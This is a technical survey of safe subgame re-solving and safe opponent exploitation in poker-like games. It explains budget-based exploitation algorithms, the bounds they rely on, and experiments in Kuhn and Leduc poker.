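In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who re-solves part of a strategy protects their own guarantee by keeping the opponent's values from rising, because one player's loss is the other's gain. With more players, one opponent's loss can also be another opponent's gain. Pluribus, a program that beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019, re-solved during play without any such guarantee.

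Li and Huang (2026), in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*, call re-solving safe in this case if it does not raise the best-response gap of the players' strategies. This gap is the most that any single player could gain by switching to a best response while the others keep their strategies. Keeping the gap from rising is different from protecting the resolver's guarantee, because the gap is zero in every Nash equilibrium, including equilibria like the one in Chicken, where the equilibrium strategy guarantees less than the security value.

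The two standards can disagree even in a two-player zero-sum game. In one example, the opponent can stop, which gives it 1 and the resolver −1, or continue. If it continues, the resolver chooses either 0 for both players or 1 for itself and −1 for the opponent. In the blueprint, the opponent continues and the resolver chooses 0. If the resolver switches to taking the 1, its guarantee stays at −1, because the opponent can still stop. But the best-response gap rises from 1 to 2, because continuing now gives the opponent −1 instead of 0, while stopping still gives it 1.

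Li and Huang prove that when one resolver changes its strategy in one part, the gap rises by at most

max(ε, A − ε + Σ M + Θ).

- A is the most that the resolver could gain by changing its play in the part while the others follow the blueprint.
- ε is how much of A the new strategy fails to collect.
- Each opponent has its own M, which measures how much it could gain over its blueprint values by a best reply inside the part. The calculation adds up these gains over the opponent's entrances and weights each one by the probability that the others lead there.
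- Θ limits how much the players' total payoff can change. It is zero if the payoffs always add up to the same number, as in poker without a house fee.

A player's gain from a best response is its best-response payoff minus its actual payoff. The resolver's best-response payoff does not change, because no other player's strategy has changed, so its gain rises by at most ε. An opponent's best-response payoff rises by at most its M. Its actual payoff may also fall, and if the players' total payoff is constant, the other players' payoffs must together rise by the same amount. The resolver's payoff rises by A − ε, and each remaining opponent's payoff rises by at most its own M. Adding these amounts gives the bound.

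The sum must include every opponent. In a three-player example, the resolver changes to a move that takes 1 from player j and gives it to player k. Player j could avoid the loss by switching its own move, so j's best-response payoff is unchanged and its M is 0. But j can now gain 1 by switching, which raises the gap from 0 to 1. Only k's M, which is 1, reflects this increase. The resolver's guarantee also falls from 0 to −1, because it would still lose 1 to k if j switched.

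The standard opt-out game does not carry over to games with several opponents either. Its opening draw weights positions by chance and the resolver's earlier moves, but each opponent's odds of being in a position also depend on what the other opponents did. Li and Huang found cases close to equilibrium in which the usual calculation gives clearly negative margins even though the resolver has changed nothing. They therefore compute the bound after re-solving and return to the blueprint if the bound exceeds a tolerance.

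They tested this rule on three-player Leduc and three-player Kuhn poker, a very small poker game, with blueprints of varying quality. They counted an update as harmful if it raised the gap by more than 0.02 antes, and the rule accepted an update if a slightly sharper form of the bound was at most 0.02.

| New strategy | Kuhn: harmful | Kuhn: accepted | Leduc: harmful | Leduc: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
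| Best response to the blueprint opponents | 80% | 5% | 12% | 80% |
| Standard opt-out | 29% | 41% | 2% | 86% |
| Opt-out with starting odds from everyone's blueprint moves | 20% | 43% | 2% | 87% |

The rule accepted no harmful updates, as the theorem already implies. Its acceptance rates show that it also rejected many harmless improvements in Kuhn poker. With a tolerance of zero, it accepted about half of the updates in Leduc and none in Kuhn. With six players, a typical opt-out calculation took 170 minutes and the check took 27 seconds. In games this small, however, measuring the gap in the whole game took about as long as the check.

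The bound applies to one resolver at a time. It requires exact best replies to the end of the game, but programs for large games usually stop earlier and estimate the rest. It also considers each opponent's deviation separately, with the other players following the blueprint, so it does not limit what two opponents could take from the resolver by changing their strategies together.

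## How far a player can safely deviate to exploit a weak opponent

The re-solving methods above try to make a strategy harder to beat. A player facing a weak opponent may instead want to win more than the value of the game by adapting to the opponent's habits. In a two-player zero-sum game played once, the strategies that keep the player's guarantee form a set that we can write down, so we know exactly how far the player can safely adapt. If the same players meet many times, the player can sometimes leave this set by risking only what the opponent has already given away. All the games below are two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall.

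### The set of safe strategies

A strategy is safe if its guarantee is at least the value of the game. For a game written as a table, this means the player's expected payoff is at least the value against each of the opponent's moves. Let r, p and s be the probabilities with which a player chooses Rock, Paper and Scissors, where the payoff is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the value is 0. The player's expected payoffs against Rock, Paper and Scissors are p − s, s − r and r − p. A safe strategy requires all three to be at least 0. They add up to 0, so each must be 0, and the only safe strategy is to choose each move with probability 1/3.

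Ponssard's poker game, in which player 2 answers raises without seeing player 1's card, gives player 2 more room to deviate safely. To stay safe, player 2 must call a large raise with probability exactly 1/3, but can call a small raise with any probability from 1/2 to 2/3. If player 2 thinks player 1 makes small raises mostly with Low cards, it should call them with probability 2/3. If those cards are always Low, player 2 then wins an average of 1/3 from each small raise, compared with nothing if it called half the time. Whatever player 1 does, player 2 still loses at most 5/6 per hand on average.

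In games with several moves, a player's probabilities at successive information sets multiply, so the expected payoff is not linear in them. The sequence form, which Bernhard von Stengel published in 1996, avoids this problem by giving each sequence of the player's own moves a weight equal to the product of the player's probabilities along it. A player who bets with probability 1/2 in the first round, and then bets again with probability 1/3, gives "bet, bet" a weight of 1/6 and "bet, check" a weight of 1/3. These add up to 1/2, the weight of the first bet. Likewise, at every information set, the weights of the sequences that continue from it add up to the weight of the sequence that leads to it. Perfect recall ensures that only one sequence leads there.

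The probability of an ending is the player's weight times the opponent's weight times the probability of the chance moves, so the expected payoff against any fixed opponent is linear in the player's weights. Testing a strategy against every opponent strategy would still take too long. A safety test can instead assign each opponent information set a ceiling on what the opponent can still win from there, weighted by the probability that chance and the player's own moves lead to it. For each move at the set, the ceiling must be at least what the opponent wins in plays that end before its next turn, plus the ceilings of the sets where it may move next. The strategy is safe if the ceilings at the opponent's first information sets, plus what it wins in plays that end before it moves, total no more than the opponent's own value. This is the accumulation theorem from the opponent's side.

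All these conditions are linear in the weights and the ceilings, so the safe strategies of any finite game form a polytope, a region with flat sides such as a polygon or a cube. Linear programming can find the safe strategy that earns the most against a given model of the opponent.

### Any choice within the set

The model can be wrong without endangering the guarantee. Guo (2026), in *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring*, states this for a player that starts from a blueprint x₀ and accepts an expected loss of up to ρ per hand. Write W(x) for the guarantee of a strategy x. The permitted set is

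S(ρ) = all strategies x with W(x) ≥ W(x₀) − ρ.

By the floor-preservation theorem, any rule for choosing a strategy from S(ρ), based on any data or model, earns at least W(x₀) − ρ against every opponent, because every strategy in the set has that guarantee regardless of why it was chosen. The guarantee holds even if the opponent adapts to everything that happened in earlier hands, provided that it cannot foresee the player's random choices. If x₀ is an equilibrium strategy and ρ is 0, S(ρ) is the set of safe strategies.

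The theorem covers a strategy that a player chooses before the hand and follows to its end. A player who switches between permitted strategies during a hand may end up playing a combination outside the permitted set. Safe re-solving addresses this problem.

In rock-paper-scissors, a player can gain more against a predictable opponent by accepting a worst-case loss. Suppose the player expects the opponent to play Scissors and accepts a worst-case loss of ρ. The table lists the player's best mixed strategies.

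| Allowed loss | Rock, Paper, Scissors | Payoff if the opponent plays Scissors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 |
| 1/6 | 1/2, 1/6, 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/3 | 2/3, 0, 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | 5/6, 0, 1/6 | 5/6 |
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |

In Rock-Paper-Scissors, a player facing an opponent who always plays Scissors can move probability from Paper to Rock and leave Scissors alone. Each unit of risk then adds two units of expected gain, until the possible loss reaches 1/3 and the player no longer plays Paper. After that, each further unit of risk adds only half a unit. Mixing Rock with the safe strategy would instead add one unit of gain for each unit of risk throughout. In matching pennies, *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) finds that every gain from exploitation requires an equal amount of risk.

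### Which mistakes are gifts

When the same game repeats, a player is safe if its expected total over T rounds is at least T times the value v, whatever the opponent does. Playing a safe strategy in every round achieves this. Ganzfried and Sandholm had conjectured that a player could not exploit an opponent any further without risking the value. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015), they disproved the conjecture and showed that further exploitation is possible exactly when the opponent has a strategy that can give gifts. According to Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, a strategy can give gifts if the player has an equilibrium strategy to which it is not a best response.

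Gifts are necessary. Suppose there are none, so that every safe strategy earns exactly v against every opponent strategy. Consider the first round in which the player's rule might use an unsafe strategy, which guarantees only v − e. The opponent can make the moves that may lead the player to use it, and the player earns exactly v per round until then. The opponent can then hold the player to v − e for that round and play its own equilibrium strategy afterwards, so the player never recovers the loss and its expected total falls below Tv.

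Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts. An opponent who always plays Rock is easy to beat, but the safe strategy earns 0 against every strategy, including Rock. A player who switches to Paper risks a loss with no gifts to offset it. Never bluffing in Ponssard's game is a similar weakness. Against player 2's equilibrium mixture, player 1 earns 0 with a Low card whether it makes a large raise or drops, so player 2 gains nothing from the missing bluffs until player 2 stops calling.

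*On the Exploitability of FTRL Dynamics* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) studies a common family of learning rules that shift probability towards moves that have done well so far. It shows that a fixed opponent's total gain from a learner using such a rule grows with the number of the learner's suboptimal moves, and disappears if the learner has none.

If rock-paper-scissors has a fourth move, an empty hand that loses 1 to each of the other three and ties with itself, the value is still 0 and the safe strategy is still 1/3 on each of the original moves. An opponent who shows the empty hand gives that strategy an expected payoff of 1. The player can then play pure Rock for one round and still have an expected total of at least 0, because the worst case is meeting Paper and losing 1.

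### Risking only what has been won in expectation

Ganzfried and Sandholm turned this into an algorithm whose name, Risk What You've Won in Expectation, describes it well. The player keeps a budget k, which starts at 0, and proceeds as follows in every round:

1. Among all strategies whose guarantee is at least v − k, choose the one that earns the most against the current model of the opponent.
2. Play it, and observe the opponent's move.
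3. Calculate the expected payoff of the chosen strategy against that move, averaging over the player's own randomisation, and add the amount by which it exceeds v to k. If it is below v, k falls.

The table follows five rounds of the game with the empty hand, for a player who expects the opponent to favour Scissors.

| Round | Budget before | Player's strategy | Opponent's move | Expected payoff | Budget after |
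|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/3 each | Empty hand | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | Rock | Scissors | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | Rock | Paper | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | Rock | Paper | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1/3 each | Paper | 0 | 0 |

The budget can never become negative. The strategy chosen in round t guarantees at least v − k, so the expected payoff falls short of v by at most k, which is all that the update can take away. Write u₁, …, u_T for the expected payoffs in step 3. Each update adds u_t − v, so after T rounds

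u₁ + u₂ + … + u_T = Tv + (final budget) ≥ Tv.

The player's actual winnings have the same expected total, because the opponent chooses its move without seeing the results of the player's coin flips. The guarantee therefore holds after any number of rounds, even against an opponent who knows the algorithm and the current budget.

The algorithm does not ensure that the player does at least as well as it would have by playing its equilibrium strategy throughout. In the table, the player ends with an expected total of 0. If it had played equal probabilities in all five rounds, it would have kept the 1 that the opponent gave away in the first. By following the algorithm, the player risks that 1 for the chance of winning more, and an opponent who makes one deliberate mistake can take it back.

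Using actual winnings as the budget would break the guarantee. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, suppose the player uses the safe strategy in both rounds, except that it plays pure Rock in the second if it won the first. It wins the first round with probability 1/3, whatever the opponent does. An opponent who knows the rule then plays Paper, so the player's expected total over the two rounds is 1/3 × (−1) = −1/3. The game's value of 0 already accounts for the chance of a lucky first win. For the same reason, a player in the Left/Right tree could not safely gamble with a gain that came from a coin toss.

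### When the cards stay hidden

In poker, one hand shows only how the opponent played the cards it held, not how it would have played others. The budget must therefore rise only by what the player can prove from the observed play. Jeary and Turrini, following Ganzfried and Sandholm, calculate the player's expected payoff against an opponent who makes the observed moves with the observed cards and otherwise replies as well as possible. The opponent's real strategy also made those moves, so it cannot be better for the opponent than this one, and the calculation never overestimates the player's expected payoff.

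If the opponent's cards stay hidden, the player has to make the same calculation for every holding consistent with the moves it saw and use the lowest result. The proof of safety does not change, because the real holding is one of those considered.

In Ponssard's game, player 2's budget can depend on whether it sees player 1's card. Suppose player 2 calls small raises with probability 2/3. If it calls one and sees a Low card, its budget rises by 1/6. This is because player 1 loses an average of 1/3 by raising with Low, when it would have lost nothing by dropping, and Low comes up in half of all hands. If player 2 drops, it doesn't see the card, and its budget stays the same. Player 1 may have held High, and a small raise with High earns 5/3 against this strategy, as much as a large one, so the raise may not have been a mistake.

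Player 2 can do better by calling small raises with probability 5/9. The raise then lowers player 1's average payoff by 1/9 with either card, so the budget rises by 1/18 whether or not player 2 sees the card. Ponssard found the same calling probability when he let the chance of mistakes shrink to zero.

Player 2 needs a budget of 1/6 to drop safely after every raise for one hand. Against a player 1 who raises only with High, player 2 then loses an average of 1/2 per hand instead of 5/6. If player 1 drops in such a hand, it passes up a guaranteed 1, and player 2's budget rises from 1/6 to 1/2, enough for three more hands. If player 1 makes a large raise instead, the budget falls to 0. The budget rises by only 1/12 per hand on average, although player 2's expected gain is 1/3, because player 2 sees what player 1 does with only one card per hand, and the budget is calculated as if player 1 would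 play the other card perfectly.

### When to spend the budget

A player may prefer to wait before deviating, since its model of the opponent improves with every round. Ganzfried and Sandholm also considered algorithms that start with the equilibrium strategy that does best against the model and later switch to a full best response. One switches whenever the budget covers the risk of the next round, and another waits until the budget covers every remaining round.

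Experiments in three-card Kuhn poker compared these methods. Those that used gifts aggressively won significantly more than a player who only chose among equilibrium strategies. Against strong opponents who adapted, all the safe methods did significantly better than an ordinary best response to a model of the opponent.

### A rule that is safe only in the long run

McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, proposed an earlier rule similar to the budget rule. They call a strategy ε-safe if it guarantees at least v − ε. Their algorithm, Safe Policy Selection, updates ε as described above but also adds a small allowance f(t) in each round t. The sum of these allowances may grow without limit, as long as their average tends to 0.

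They used f(t) = β/t, where β is the difference between the value and the lowest payoff in the game. In rock-paper-scissors β is 1, so the player may choose a pure move in the first round. The expected total can fall short of the value by at most the sum of the allowances, which over 1,000 rounds is about 7.5 points, or 0.0075 per round. The average shortfall approaches zero as the game goes on, but after any finite number of rounds the player may be below the value. Jeary and Turrini consider this the main theoretical drawback.

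The rule's advantage is that it lets a player deviate even when the opponent gives no gifts. McCracken and Bowling tested it in ordinary rock-paper-scissors with 25 programs from an international competition, one of which played at random. Each program played every other for 1,000 games, and they ran 50 such tournaments for each setting. In each modified tournament, one program followed its own recommendation only as far as ε allowed. Of the 24 programs that modelled their opponents, 15 scored significantly more with the rule and four scored less, though not significantly. Five of the original programs had negative totals, but all 24 modified versions had positive totals. The random player, which follows the equilibrium strategy, finished 20th.

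Even a small starting budget can let a player fully exploit a weak opponent within a few rounds. Suppose a player in ordinary rock-paper-scissors starts with a budget of 0.1 that doesn't come from any gift, and correctly expects Scissors every time. Using the table of best mixtures, the player earns 0.2 in the first round, which raises the budget to 0.3. They earn 0.6 in the second round and 0.95 in the third, raising the budget to 0.9 and then 1.85. From the fourth round on, they can play pure Rock. If the opponent is hostile, the player's total expected loss is still at most 0.1, however long they play.

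The condition about gifts is correct, but it is very sensitive to the requirement that the expected loss be exactly zero. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) relaxes this requirement for repeated zero-sum games by combining minimax play with regret minimisation, the kind of learning behind CFR. The player's total expected loss stays below a constant, while its gain from an exploitable opponent can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. A player who can tolerate a small total loss therefore has little reason to require zero expected loss.

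### When the player has only an approximate equilibrium

The strict algorithm needs at least one strategy that guarantees v exactly. Programs for large poker games have only a blueprint, whose guarantee is somewhat lower, so with a budget of 0 they would have no strategy they could play. Jeary and Turrini therefore replace v with the blueprint's own guarantee, v′, and call the resulting property prime-safety. Their main algorithm plays the blueprint until the budget is at least as large as the risk of a best response to the model, with both the budget and the risk measured from v′. The proof is otherwise the same, and the expected total after T rounds is at least Tv′. Jeary and Turrini adapted three of Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms in this way and report gains over the unmodified blueprint in simplified forms of poker.

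With this change, an opponent can give a gift without making a mistake by the usual standard. Suppose a flawed blueprint for ordinary rock-paper-scissors plays Rock with probability 0.4 and the other moves with 0.3 each. It loses 0.1 on average to Paper, so v′ = −0.1. An opponent who plays each move with probability 1/3 makes no mistake by the usual standard and holds the player to 0 on average. But this opponent fails to exploit the blueprint, so the player gets 0.1 more than v′ per round on average, and the budget rises by that amount. After nine rounds it has grown by an average of 0.9, which is enough to allow a round of pure Rock.

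Safe Exploitation Search (Liu and colleagues, 2022) adds exploitation to re-solving, in which a program refines its strategy for the part of the game that play has reached. A setting lets the program move gradually between cautious re-solving and a best response to the opponent model. Liu and colleagues give an upper bound on the exploitability of the resulting strategy. Jeary and Turrini note that this notion of safety differs from theirs because it concerns one game at a time and does not carry gifts from one round to the next.

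In *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue that the traditional standard is "overly rigorous", since programs for large games are exploitable anyway. Their alternative, adaptation safety, requires that trying to exploit an opponent not make a program more exploitable. They prove that their search method, OX-Search, meets this standard even if its model of the opponent is inaccurate. In popular poker games, OX-Search was less exploitable than earlier methods and won more from weak opponents.

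### Checking the strategy before playing it

A player can also let any procedure propose a strategy, then measure that strategy's guarantee before using it. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) does this with a fixed budget for each hand. Its program records how often the opponent takes each kind of action and waits until the evidence shows a clear departure from equilibrium. The probability that it ever wrongly detects a departure during a match is at most 5%. Its model of the opponent then includes only the smallest departure consistent with the data.

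The program chooses a reply, called a restricted Nash response, by solving a game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability p and plays freely otherwise. For a model that always plays Scissors in rock-paper-scissors, the reply is the safe strategy if p is below 1/3, Rock with probability 2/3 and Scissors with probability 1/3 if p is between 1/3 and 2/3, and always Rock if p is above 2/3. The middle reply gets two-thirds of the maximum gain for one-third of the maximum risk. Since the risk can jump as p changes, the program calculates an unrestricted opponent's best response to each candidate reply and plays the candidate only if its worst-case loss is within the budget. Otherwise it tries a smaller p.

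Li and Huang tested the method in Leduc hold'em on 24 scripted opponents, with a budget of 0.15 chips per hand. Once its play had settled, it gained 6.2 times as much as a rule that waits for enough evidence and then switches all at once. In Liar's Dice the ratio was 5.8. The switching rule never switched against any of the 12 Leduc opponents whose mistakes were small and spread over many decisions. A program that immediately played a best response to its cautious model lost 0.66 chips per hand against one of these 12.

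The comparison that best isolates the final check used the same model and the same p, but mixed the equilibrium strategy with a best response instead of solving the restricted game. The mixture's exploitability was 2.04 chips per hand, almost 14 times the budget. In 36,000 hands across three games, Li and Huang found no case in which a strategy that had passed the check exceeded its limit, as expected, because the check is an exact calculation in games of this size. Gains were limited in short matches of the larger Leduc variant, where the program often had too little evidence to exploit anything.

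Guo deals with missing evidence. In poker, a player who folds does not show its cards, so an observer who counts only the hands that reach a showdown gets a distorted picture. Suppose one opponent, facing a bet, folds 10% of its strong hands and 50% of its weak ones, while another folds 50% of its strong hands and 10% of its weak ones. If strong and weak hands are equally common, an observer sees each opponent fold 30% of the time. Showdowns contain only calls, so an estimate based on them alone puts every fold rate at zero, however many hands it includes.

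Guo's remedy is to bet deliberately and continue to a showdown whenever the opponent does not fold. The player knows how often each hand is dealt and can count how often the opponent calls with it, so the difference is how often the opponent folds it. The first opponent is dealt a strong hand in 50% of deals and calls with one in 45% of deals, so they fold a strong hand in 5% of deals.

The player can collect this evidence only through test bets from the permitted set, which limits how quickly it learns. In Ponssard's game, player 2 sees the card only by calling, and a safe strategy can call a large raise only 1/3 of the time. If player 2 accepts a loss of ρ per hand, it can call with probability 1/3 + ρ. More generally, Guo proves that a player's maximum ability to reach a particular decision of the opponent rises with ρ in straight segments, each no steeper than the one before. The number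 of hands needed for a given precision is roughly inversely proportional to the fraction of hands that provide evidence.

In a test with one million hands against an opponent who folded too often in the last betting round, the program could certify a gain of 0.692 with the method, up from 0.485 using public actions alone. In a harder test, where the opponent's public behaviour was identical to an equilibrium player's, the program detected the difference in all 30 simulations and raised no alarm against the control opponent.

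### What "safe" refers to

These researchers use the word "safe" for several different promises.

| Method | Level the player should not fall below | Permitted shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Ganzfried and Sandholm | Value of the game | None in expected total |
| McCracken and Bowling | Value of the game | A total whose average per round tends to 0 |
| Jeary and Turrini | Guarantee of the starting strategy | None in expected total |
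| Safe Exploitation Search | Guarantee of the strategy it refines | A bounded amount |
| Ge and colleagues | Guarantee of the strategy used when not exploiting | None |
| Li and Huang | Value of the game, or a close estimate | A fixed amount in every hand |
| Guo | Guarantee of the blueprint | A fixed amount in every hand |

*Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* (2011) adds a statistical version of safety, in which the player's expected payoff exceeds the minimax value with high probability. That probability is the chance that the opponent's true strategy is among those the player considers possible.

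One objection to methods that start from a blueprint is that they call a strategy safe if it guarantees at least as much as the blueprint, even when the blueprint guarantees less than the value of the game. The worse the blueprint, the more strategies count as safe. In rock-paper-scissors, a blueprint that always plays Rock guarantees only −1, the lowest payoff in the game, so every strategy is safe by this definition. A program could match the guarantee of one of Brown and Sandholm's weaker poker blueprints and still lose at almost twice the rate at which Libratus beat professionals.

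The objection is correct about the absolute claim, but the relative claim is still meaningful, because a player who would otherwise have used the blueprint gives up no guarantee. In a game too large to solve, the player may have no better strategy available. The relative claim compares only worst cases, however. In the example with the flawed blueprint, the original strategy earns 0 per round against an opponent who always plays each move with probability 1/3. An opponent who plays that way only until the program switches to pure Rock, and then plays Paper, can win back what the program calculates it has been given. A report of relative safety should therefore also state the blueprint's exploitability.

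The fixed allowances of Li and Huang and of Guo also weaken the guarantee because they add up. At 0.15 chips per hand, a program could fall 120 chips below the value in expectation over the 800 hands of a Leduc match without exceeding its allowance. The budget of Ganzfried and Sandholm avoids this loss, but it doesn't let the player risk anything until the opponent has made a mistake.

A player has to be able to measure whichever level it chooses. Li and Huang's exact check is easy in Leduc hold'em but infeasible in no-limit Texas hold'em.
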